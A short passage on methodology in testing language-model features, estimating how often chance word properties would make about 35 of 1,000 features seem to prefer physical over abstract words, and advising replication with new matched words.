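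With so few words, coincidences are likely. Suppose that each of 1,000 features responds to some irrelevant property that any given word has a 20 per cent chance of having. The chance that at least three of the ten physical words have the property and none of the abstract words do is about 0.32 × 0.11, or 3.5 per cent. About 35 of the features would then seem to favour physical things in every prompt. The best remedy is to repeat the test with new words, matched between the groups for length, frequency and spelling. A feature for minerals should still respond to "basalt" and "quartz", which don't contain an "m".
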